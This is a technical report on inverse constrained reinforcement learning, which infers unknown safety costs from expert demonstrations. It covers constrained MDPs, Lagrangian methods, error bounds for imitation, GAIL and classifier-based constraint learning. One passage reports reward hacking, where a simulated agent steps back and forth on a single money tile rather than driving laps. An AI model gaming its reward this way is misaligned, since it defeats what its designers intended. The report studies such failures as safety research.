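# Learning safe behaviour from expert demonstrations when the cost function is unknown

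## What is the learner given, and what is hidden from it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward that measures its progress, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may do in the process. Most of its methods assume that somebody has written those limits in a form a computer can evaluate. When nobody has, recordings of an expert who stayed within the limits may provide part of the missing information. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer the limits from such recordings.

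*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with a typical example, merging onto a highway. A driver can slip into a small gap in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but the same gap is dangerous in bad weather when there are few cars and they are moving fast. Human drivers set their own minimum gap and speed limit based on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Even someone who merges safely every day could hardly write that habit down as a formula. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) names toxic chatbot replies and surgical robotics as other areas where it is hard to assign a harm score to every step.

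### Reward, cost and limit

The formal model divides time into steps. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$ (such as the positions and speeds of the cars) and takes an action $a$ (such as steering, braking or accelerating). It chooses the action using its policy $\pi$, which gives a probability to each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that measures progress on the task. A recorded sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

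Harm gets a number of its own. The cost function $c(s,a)$ measures harm or rule-breaking at each step, and it can be very plain. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from the company OpenAI, by default charges 1 when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe. (Control engineers often use "cost" for negative reward. Here it always means harm, kept apart from the reward.)

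The standard model that holds both numbers is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's problem is to

$$\text{maximise } J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The first sum is a policy's expected total reward, and the second is its expected total cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, though researchers often leave it out for short tasks. The cost limit $d$ is the most total cost a policy may incur and still count as safe. In Safety Gym, a person chooses $d$.

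In a toy example, an agent has to cross a small map of connected cells. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The short route passes through a hazard cell and takes 4 steps, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. A detour around the hazard takes 7 steps, for a return of 3. The cost function assigns 1 to entering the hazard cell and 0 to everything else, and neither rewards nor costs are discounted. The short route has the higher return, but a cost limit of 0 allows only the detour.

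A limit of 0 makes this a hard constraint. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if no trajectory that the policy can produce violates the constraint. A limit of 0.2 makes the constraint soft, so the agent may sometimes enter the hazard as long as the average cost stays within the limit. The best policy under that limit takes the short route in one episode out of five, for an average return of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the hazard represents. It might be acceptable for scuffed paintwork, but a limit on the average is a strange standard for collisions with pedestrians. Most experimental work nevertheless uses the soft form.

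### Enforcing a cost that is known

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does harm can make it safe, but the right penalty is hard to choose. One that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and one that is too large can keep it from learning anything. In the toy problem, a penalty of 2 for entering the hazard is too small, because the short route is still worth 4 and the other route only 3. A penalty of 4 works. That figure is easy to find because we can see both routes, but Ray and colleagues note that in general nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety.

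The usual remedy is to fix the outcome and let the penalty adjust. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision: the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. Mathematically the fine is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a standard device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a "learned price of constraint violation". Training alternates between two updates. The policy update improves $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$, the reward minus the penalised cost. The multiplier update, in the form that *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for each of its constraints, is

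$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(\hat J_c-d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the cost measured in recent episodes and $\alpha$ is a step size. While measured cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises. Once cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ drifts back down, though never below zero.

In the toy map example, let $\alpha=0.8$ and the limit be 0, and suppose the agent always picks the better route at the current $\lambda$. It starts on the short route with $\lambda=0$ and a measured cost of 1, so $\lambda$ rises in steps of 0.8 until it reaches 3.2. The short route is then worth 2.8, and the agent switches to the detour. The measured cost drops to 0, and $\lambda$ stays at 3.2.

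With the soft limit of 0.2, the same procedure never settles. After the switch, cost is below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.16 a round until it is below 3 and the agent goes back through the hazard, which raises $\lambda$ by 0.64. The agent soon repeats a five-round cycle, with one round on the short route and four on the detour. The average cost is exactly 0.2, but one policy in five has a cost of 1, five times the limit.

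In real training runs, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed the same pattern of cost and multiplier swinging out of step. Their paper, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traces the swings to an update that only accumulates past violations, and damps them by letting $\lambda$ also respond to the current violation and to how fast cost is changing. It also notes that the proofs of convergence rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. This implies that training may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect, so the method's guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training.

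*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general class of policies, solving the problem through the multiplier gives the same final result as solving the constrained problem directly. This holds approximately for neural networks and other policies with a limited number of parameters, if they are flexible enough. In the toy problem, the right multiplier for the soft limit is 3, the reward that the agent gives up per avoided hazard. With this multiplier, the two routes score equally, and a policy that mixes them one to four is among the best.

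Current experiments give an idea of how much a known cost helps an agent stay within a limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, ended within the limit in 12% of the 24 settings when it ignored cost, and in 50% when it subtracted cost from the reward at a fixed rate. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) ended within the limit in 96%.

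The safety reduced reward. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward among the safe methods in only 2 of the 24 settings, against 8 for the best method in the comparison. Some of that shortfall may be due to tuning. On one task, lowering the parameter that limits the size of PPO's policy updates raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Even so, an agent that receives the true cost at every step gives up some reward to be safe, and it would be unfair to expect more of one that has to guess the cost.

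### Where the agent spends its time

Expected cost can also be written in a way that separates the agent's behaviour from the harm it does. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1 when the sum runs on without end. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave it out, which changes the scale and nothing else. They also recall an older result that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so fixing how an agent spends its time fixes how it behaves. Expected cost is then a weighted sum,

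$$J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

and it is linear in $\rho_\pi$: twice the time in a harmful state means twice the cost from that state. It is not linear in the policy itself, because a small change to an early action can redirect everything that follows. On the toy map, without discounting, expected visits take the place of shares of time. A policy that enters the hazard in one episode out of five makes 0.2 visits per episode, and at a charge of 1 per visit its expected cost is 0.2.

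With enough recordings of an expert, the learner can estimate one of the two factors in that sum, the expert's $\rho$, by counting, but the recordings don't include the other factor, $c$.

### Learning without the cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that a constraint consists of both a cost function and a limit. A learner that isn't given the constraint therefore has neither the harm score for each step nor the total harm that would be tolerable. The information it has instead varies considerably between methods.

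| Learner | Reward | Cost at each step | Safe demonstrations | Unsafe recordings | Can act in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reinforcement learning with a known cost (PPO-Lagrangian) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Behaviour cloning | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Adversarial imitation (Ho and Ermon) | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| **Central case: ICRL and related methods** | **yes** | **no** | **yes** | **no** | **yes** |
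| Offline learning from bad examples (Burnwal and colleagues) | no | no | only mixed in with others, unlabelled | yes | no |

Behaviour cloning copies the expert's action in each recorded state, while adversarial imitation trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Neither uses a reward. The learner in the last row works only from stored data. It has a small set of non-preferred trajectories, which are whole recordings labelled as bad behaviour, such as drives in which the car ran a red light. It also has a large set of unlabelled recordings that are successful but vary in safety.

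The row in bold is the central case. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes exactly this setting. The learner can observe the rewards but not the costs, doesn't know the constraints, and is given a set of trajectories that show the task done safely. It can also try actions in the environment, but this is of limited help, because an agent that crosses the hazard on the toy map collects its reward of 6 and receives no signal that anything went wrong.

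Researchers assume the reward is known because the problem otherwise has too many answers. An expert who avoids a road may be obeying a prohibition or may just dislike the road, and, as the survey by Liu and colleagues explains, many combinations of reward and constraint account for the same demonstrations. Fixing the reward leaves only the constraint unknown. This assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot, whose progress towards an address is easy to score, but it oversimplifies the goals of a human driver, who also cares about comfort and courtesy.

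In most experiments, the researchers know the cost function and hide it from the learner. Liu and colleagues, in their 2022 benchmark, write a constraint into a simulated task, train an expert on it with PPO-Lagrangian, and record the expert's runs, by default discarding any that break the constraint. The learner gets these recordings but not the cost function, which the researchers use afterwards to count violations. They write the constraint themselves because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, so recordings of real traffic provide no known constraint to score a learner against. The typical expert in this literature is therefore a trained policy with a tidy, programmable rule behind it, rather than a person whose habits are hard to write down, so the results may overstate how well the methods work.

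In the toy problem, the learner has the map, the reward and recordings of an expert who takes the detour every time. It can calculate that the expert gives up 3 units of reward per trip. If the expert is competent, something must rule out the short route, but the recordings do not show what. Any or all of the three cells between start and goal on that route could be hazardous. With a cost limit of 0, the recordings would also be the same whether entering the hazard had a cost of 1 or 100.

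## How much of the expert's safety does plain imitation carry over?

On the toy map, the learner can be as safe as the expert without knowing which cell on the short route is the hazard, because it never enters that route if it always takes the detour. More generally, expected cost is a sum weighted by occupancy, so a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure has exactly the expert's expected cost, for every possible cost function. This makes imitation the natural first approach when the cost function is unknown. But a finite set of demonstrations yields only an approximate copy, so the learner may still cause some harm that the expert avoids.

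### A bound that holds for any cost

Let $\rho_E$ be the expert's occupancy measure and $\rho_\pi$ the learner's. The usual measure of the gap between them is the total variation distance,

$$\delta=\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big| .$$

Both sets of shares add up to 1. The time that the learner spends in some places beyond what the expert spends there therefore adds up to $\delta$, and so does its shortfall everywhere else. The difference in expected cost is

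$$J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

Suppose the cost always lies between 0 and some ceiling $C_{\max}$. The sum is largest if every place where the learner spends extra time costs $C_{\max}$ and every place that it neglects costs 0. It then equals $C_{\max}\delta$, which gives

$$J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\le\frac{C_{\max}\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

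Xu, Li and Yu (2020) derive the same inequality for rewards in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. Their version has $2R_{\max}$ in place of $C_{\max}$ because their rewards can be negative as well as positive. The argument uses only an upper limit on the cost, not the cost function itself. The bound can't be improved without more information, because for any imperfect copy of the expert, some cost function reaches it.

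With $\gamma=0.99$ and $C_{\max}=1$, a policy can incur a discounted cost of at most 100. A learner with $\delta=0.02$ matches the expert for 98% of discounted time. Even if the expert incurs no cost, the bound allows the learner a discounted cost of up to 2. That may be acceptable under a soft constraint, but it doesn't show that the learner satisfies a hard one.

For a rare harm of size 1,000, the same 2% allows a cost of 2,000, equal to two such harms at the first step of every episode. To bring the bound down to 1, $\delta$ would have to be at most 0.00001, and few sets of recordings are large enough to reveal a difference that small. The ceiling is also hard to choose, because someone who can't write down the cost function may not know how bad the worst outcome is.

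The bound also covers only the average cost. An expert who does damage of 1 in every episode has the same expected cost as an imitator that does damage of 1,000 in one episode out of a thousand and none in the rest. Santara (2017), in *RAIL*, found that on several simulated control tasks, episodes with very high cost were often more common for agents trained by adversarial imitation than for the expert. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that imitation aimed at averages cannot ensure that the learner avoids such episodes as well as the expert does.

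### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on the expert's demonstrations, so the policy trains only on states the expert reached. After one mistake, the policy may face observations unlike any in the demonstrations, and its errors then compound, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains.

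Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step on the expert's path, and after the first mistake it never returns to that path and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Its expected cost is about 5 over 100 steps and about 19 over 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the cost because a longer episode has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it.

The discounted bound also grows quadratically. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between the clone's and the expert's action distributions in the states the expert visits. Xu and colleagues prove that the occupancy measures can differ by as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound on extra cost becomes $C_{\max}\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.02$ and the earlier values, this bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because no policy can incur a cost above 100.

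They also give an example in which the clone's extra cost nearly reaches the bound. An agent makes one choice at the start and then stays in a good or a bad state forever. The expert ends up in the bad state 10% of the time and the clone 15%. The choice takes up only 1% of discounted time, so the average error is 0.0005 and the bound on extra cost is 5. If the bad state costs 1 per step, the clone's extra cost is 4.95.

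More recent theory gives cloning stronger guarantees in some settings. Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. It assumes a deterministic expert that the policy class can represent, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every time step. Under these assumptions, for a given number of recordings, the bound on the gap between the policy and the expert grows only linearly with episode length, and does not grow at all if the total reward per episode has a fixed ceiling. The proof compares whole trajectories, whereas the older analysis adds up errors step by step. The result applies to any bounded total, including total harm, but the guarantee still weakens in proportion to the size of the worst harm.

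Steering and braking are a harder case because a learner can't reproduce a continuous action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would not stabilise the other. The recordings don't show which system the learner is in, and any simple policy that copies the expert well destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave less error than any of the learned policies.

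Some remedies change the policy. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the worst-case growth in error over $H$ steps at $2^H$ for ordinary cloning and $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for chunks of $k$ actions. Over 40 steps, chunks of 8 reduce the factor from about a trillion to about 59,000, which is still too large for a useful safety guarantee. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that cloning works well when the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out. That condition may be hard to meet here because a careful expert tends to stay well away from danger.

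Another remedy, the DAgger algorithm, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done in the states it reaches. Its error grows linearly with the length of the task if the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little loss. Foster and colleagues note that in the worst case, where recovery is impossible, its guarantee is no better than the classic one for cloning. Serious accidents often allow no recovery. The learner also has to get into trouble before the expert can correct it, and in the main case this report considers, there is no expert to ask.

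### Matching the expert with a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon, works on the occupancy measure directly. It needs access to the environment but no further help from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces new trajectories.
2. A classifier $D(s,a)$, usually a neural network, trains to output values near 1 for the learner's states and actions and near 0 for the expert's.
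3. The policy takes a small step towards behaviour with a lower expected total of $\log D(s,a)$, which takes the place of a cost.

With $x$ for a pair of state and action, the policy and the classifier together solve

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \sum_x\Big[\rho_E(x)\,\log\big(1-D(x)\big)+\rho_\pi(x)\,\log D(x)\Big].$$

For a fixed policy, the best possible classifier is $D^*=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. If the learner spends 6% of its time in some state and action and the expert spends 2%, the output is 0.75 and its logarithm is −0.29. If the shares are reversed, the output is 0.25 and its logarithm is −1.39. Lower values are better for the learner, so its policy moves towards states and actions that it visits less often than the expert does. Once the two occupancy measures agree, the output is 0.5 everywhere.

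GAIL trains the learner in the states that its own policy reaches, so drifting away from the expert raises its penalty. With a perfect classifier, the policy reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between occupancy measures, up to a constant. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives bounds for signals between 0 and a ceiling, which apply directly to cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a ceiling of 1, a divergence of 0.0002 limits GAIL's extra cost to 2. For behaviour cloning, a training error of 0.0002 gives a bound of 100, the most that any policy can incur. This shows that GAIL's bound grows more slowly with the horizon, but not that GAIL is 50 times safer, because the two errors measure different things.

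The guarantee also depends on the classifier. Xu and colleagues point out that a classifier that can only output constants cannot distinguish any two policies, however badly the learner behaves. A very flexible classifier can find differences that are only accidents of a small data set. Matching the recordings exactly would be a mistake anyway, because it would forbid every state and action that does not appear in them, and Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment most do not.

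GAIL also needs a lot of interaction with the environment. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, it needed about as much as training the expert from the true signal did. In a simulator this only takes time, but a physical robot could do damage while the policy is still poor.

### The worst cost in a class

GAIL grew out of apprenticeship learning, which makes the unknown cost part of the problem. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out the reasoning. The learner should incur no more cost than the expert under the true cost function. Since nobody knows that function, the learner has to meet the condition for every function in some class $\mathcal{C}$, and for this it is enough to meet it for the worst one:

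$$\min_\pi\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ \big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big].$$

(In this literature "cost" usually means the whole objective, including progress on the task. The mathematics is the same for harm alone.)

If the class contains every function between 0 and $C_{\max}$, the inner maximum is exactly the earlier bound, $C_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and only a perfect copy of the expert brings it to zero. A smaller class gives the policy more freedom to differ from the expert. Suppose we know that the harm is a weighted mix of speeding and tailgating, but we don't know the weights. A policy that does no more of either than the expert is at least as safe under any weighting, and one that does less of both is safer. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, state more generally that if the true cost lies in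 the class, the best solution never does worse than the expert on that cost and may do better. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, the expert was also keeping out of a bus lane and the class doesn't include that cost.

GAIL allows almost any cost function, rather than only those in a small class, and uses the expert's data to penalize functions that assign high cost to the expert. The classifier then supplies the worst cost function for the current policy. This function changes whenever the policy changes, and once the policy matches the expert perfectly, it assigns the same cost everywhere, so it can't serve as a cost function for another agent.

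### Where a good copy falls short

Even a perfect imitator collects no more reward than the expert, since the two-sided form of the bound shows that a policy with the expert's occupancy measure also has the expert's reward. If the expert on the toy map had overlooked a safe 5-step route worth 5, the imitator would still take the 7-step detour for a return of 3. A learner that knows the reward could look for the better route, but plain imitation doesn't use the reward.

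Plain imitation has more difficulty when the task changes. If the goal moves to the other side of the map, the old recordings end in the wrong place, and an agent that matched them would not reach the new goal. A cost function that marked the hazard cell would still apply.

Imitation also treats harmless and harmful departures alike. Suppose two learners match the expert 98% of the time, but one spends the remaining 2% in an empty lay-by and the other spends it in the oncoming lane. The expert never visits either place, so both learners have $\delta=0.02$, and the ideal classifier outputs 1, the highest possible penalty, in both places. When data and training time are limited, this signal doesn't direct the learner to correct the dangerous error first.

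### Adding a safety layer

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) uses imitation for driving style and enforces safety separately, with a final layer added to a GAIL policy that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. An action counts as safe if some manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, would still avoid a collision afterwards, whatever the other drivers did within assumed limits. The method divides the possible accelerations into a grid of boxes and checks each box. If the policy proposes an action in an unsafe box, the layer moves it to the nearest safe one. If no box is safe, the car carries out a stored fallback manoeuvre. If at least one safe action exists at the start, the car stays safe for the whole episode, as long as the assumptions hold.

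In tests on drone recordings of highway traffic, ordinary GAIL crashed or left the road in 11% or 13% of runs, depending on the type of policy, while the fail-safe versions did so in none. Adding a collision penalty to GAIL's training signal did not help, with rates of 11% and 22%. The safety layer made the imitation less accurate, increasing the average distance from the real driver's path by 26% to 32% compared with GAIL. The other cars replayed their recorded paths and could not react, and the researchers removed vehicles behind the learner, so the test was easier than real traffic.

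Geiger and Straehle also argue for using the safety layer during training. A layer added only after training can push the car somewhere safe, such as the side strip of a road, from which it never learned to continue. The imitation error can then grow quadratically with the length of the drive instead of linearly. In the highway test, the difference between the two approaches was small.

The guarantee requires a lot of knowledge that the recordings don't contain. The designer has to supply a model of how the car moves, limits on the speed and acceleration of other drivers, a set of fallback manoeuvres, and, for the strictest version, a bound on how fast danger can change with the action. The designer also has to supply a safety cost, here based on the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge. Such a cost is easy to write down for collisions but would be much harder to write down for the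 social norms of merging, which are part of the reason for learning from demonstrations.

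## How does a classifier take the place of the cost function?

Plain imitation ignores the reward, even though the reward helps to explain why an expert avoids a state. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) divides the states missing from the demonstrations into those that are forbidden and those that are allowed but offer little reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to separate the two groups by inferring that an option is probably forbidden if it would have earned the expert more and the expert never took it.

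The earliest version of the method produces a list of forbidden states and actions. Later versions train a classifier and use its output in place of the unknown cost function in constrained reinforcement learning.

### Scoring a constraint by likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the inference into a calculation. They assume that the expert picks whole trajectories at random, with a strong preference for high reward. Let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, and let $C$ be a set of forbidden states and actions. A trajectory that avoids $C$ has probability

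$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'\text{ avoids }C}e^{\beta R(\tau')},$$

and any other trajectory has probability 0. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the expert pursues reward. At $\beta=0$ the expert acts at random, and at very large $\beta$ the expert always takes the best allowed trajectory. The probability of a set of independent demonstrations is the product of their separate probabilities, and the learner looks for the $C$ that makes this product largest.

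On the toy map, the short route is worth 6 and the detour 3. If $\beta=1$ and these are the only two routes, the detour has probability $e^3/(e^6+e^3)=1/(1+e^3)$, or about 0.047, without a constraint. Forbidding the hazard cell leaves only the detour, so its probability becomes 1. The constraint therefore raises the log-likelihood by about 3.05 for each recording of the detour. For ten recordings the increase is about 30, so they are about 17 trillion times more probable with the constraint than without it.

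The strength of the evidence depends on $\beta$. For a careless expert with $\beta=0.1$, the detour has probability 0.43 even without a constraint, so ten recordings add only 8.5.

In the general case too, the reward of each demonstration is fixed, so the choice of $C$ affects the likelihood only through $Z(C)$, as long as $C$ rules out none of the demonstrations. The best constraint removes the most probability from trajectories the expert never took. High-reward trajectories have most of that probability, so maximizing the likelihood rules them out first.

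Without further restrictions, the best answer is always to forbid everything that the demonstrations don't contain. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy algorithm. At each step, it forbids the single state, action or feature of the environment whose exclusion removes the most remaining probability. After two steps, the forbidden set removes at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and this guarantee never falls below 63%, however many steps follow.

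The algorithm stops when another addition barely improves the match between the predicted trajectories and the recorded ones. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which, unlike the likelihood, doesn't grow with the number of recordings. On the toy map, forbidding the hazard cell lowers the divergence from 3.05 to 0. Forbidding a second cell on the short route doesn't lower it further, so the algorithm stops after one. Any of the three cells on that route would have scored equally well.

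Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. For the volunteers, they first learned a reward from walks through the empty room. The algorithm then found the obstacle but also marked three free cells as blocked. On the grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence from the recordings was no evidence of a ban.

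### Replacing the list with a classifier

A greedy search has to check candidates one at a time, which is impossible when states are continuous, like a car's position and speed. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm also needs a model of how each action changes the state. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by replacing the list of candidates with a neural network classifier $\phi(s,a)$, whose output ranges from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). This is the reverse of the GAIL classifier described earlier, whose outputs are near 0 for the expert. A trajectory's score is the product of the outputs at its steps, $\phi(\tau)=\prod_t\phi(s_t,a_t)$, so one forbidden step rules out the whole trajectory.

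The score replaces the yes-or-no test for whether a trajectory avoids $C$. The average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta R(\tau_i)+\log\phi(\tau_i)\big]-\log\int e^{\beta R(\tau)}\phi(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Nobody could compute the integral over all trajectories in a large environment, but training needs only its gradient. That turns out to be an average over the trajectories of a particular policy $\pi_\phi$, which takes each trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}\phi(\tau)$. The full gradient is

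$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\phi(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla\log\phi(\tau)\big].$$

The first term raises the classifier's output on the expert's steps, and the second lowers it on the policy's steps. Where the policy behaves like the expert, the terms cancel. The output therefore falls mainly on steps that the policy takes to gain reward but the expert does not take.

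Suppose the classifier gives 1 everywhere on the toy map except at the hazard cell, where it gives $z$. The short route then has probability $ze^3/(1+ze^3)$ under $\pi_\phi$, which is 95% at $z=1$, 91% at $z=0.5$, 50% at $z=0.05$ and 2% at $z=0.001$. The downward push on $\log z$ equals this probability, so it is strong while the short route is likely and fades as the policy switches to the detour. An output of 0.5 makes little difference in this model because halving a trajectory's score offsets only about 0.7 units of reward.

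With a limited number of demonstrations, a neural network can still learn to reject almost everything else. Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser, a term that discourages this, by subtracting

$$\kappa\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\phi(\tau)\big|$$

from the objective, where $\kappa$ is a small constant and the sum runs over the expert's and the policy's trajectories. It favours outputs near 1, and so the least restrictive constraint that still explains the demonstrations. It has no direct effect on places that neither the expert nor the policy visits. In grid-world tests by Liu and colleagues for their 2022 benchmark, the learned constraint was usually still larger than the true one, with or without this kind of term.

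### The training loop

The classifier needs trajectories from a policy that respects the current constraint, and the policy needs a classifier that defines the constraint. Training therefore alternates between them:

1. Train the policy to collect reward while keeping the cost given by the current classifier within a limit.
2. Run the policy and record a batch of its trajectories.
3. Update the classifier with the gradient above, raising its output on the expert's steps and lowering it on the recorded ones.
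4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with the same policy, and stop early if the classifier has changed too much since step 1.
5. Return to step 1, until the policy behaves like the expert.

Step 1 is an ordinary constrained problem, with one minus the classifier's score as the cost:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)+\frac1\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[1-\phi(\tau)\big]\le d .$$

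The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, and rewarding it keeps the policy close to the noisy expert that the likelihood model assumes. Anwar and colleagues solve the problem with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. They want hard constraints, which would mean setting $d$ to 0, but the network's output never quite reaches 1, so no policy would satisfy that limit. They use a very small $d$ instead.

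This makes the policy more cautious than the likelihood model while the classifier's output is still uncertain. If the output at the hazard cell is 0.5, the model gives the short route a probability of 91%, but a limit of 0.01 allows it in at most 2% of episodes. The policy then almost never visits the hazard, so the gradient does little to lower the output further. The final value at a forbidden cell may therefore be well above 0, and it should not be read as the probability that the cell is safe. An agent that reused the same classifier with a limit of 0.2 could take the short route in 40% of episodes.

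Training the policy is the slow part, which is why step 4 reuses it. The recorded trajectories then come from a policy that is slightly out of date, and Anwar and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. Each recorded step gets the weight

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{\phi_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{\phi_{\text{old}}(s,a)},$$

so a step that the classifier has since come to reject counts for less. The derivation assumes that the integral in the likelihood has hardly changed. If the output at the hazard cell drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the weighted recordings imply that the short route's share is 45%, whereas the model's new share is 83%. The early stop in step 4 guards against errors like this by limiting the estimated KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. When Anwar and colleagues switched off the weights or the early stop on a simulated two-legged robot, the results got worse.

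The first test was a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. A simulated agent was meant to drive laps around a track and collect money from marked tiles, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on a single tile. The expert drove laps, and the agent did too when given the constraint learned from the expert. In two robot tasks where moving backwards was easier than moving forwards and a hidden boundary stood behind the robot, the learned constraint also brought the agent to the expert's level. Each of these constraints ruled out a single, very profitable behaviour, which is the easiest kind to detect with this method.

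### What multiplication does to long trajectories

A trajectory's score is the product of the classifier's outputs at each step, so it can fall quickly even when each output is close to 1, which would mean certainty that the step is allowed. If the output is 0.99 at every step, the score is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. The corresponding costs are 0.63 and almost 1, the maximum. To keep the cost of a 1,000-step trajectory below 0.1, the output would have to average about 0.9999. One of the robot tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark lasts 1,000 steps, and three others run for up to 500.

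Near the maximum, very different trajectories also have almost the same cost. A 1,000-step trajectory that scores 0.99 at every step has a cost of 0.99996, even though the classifier classifies every step as safe. A trajectory with one clear violation, scoring 0.001 at that step and 1 at the other 999, has a cost of 0.999.

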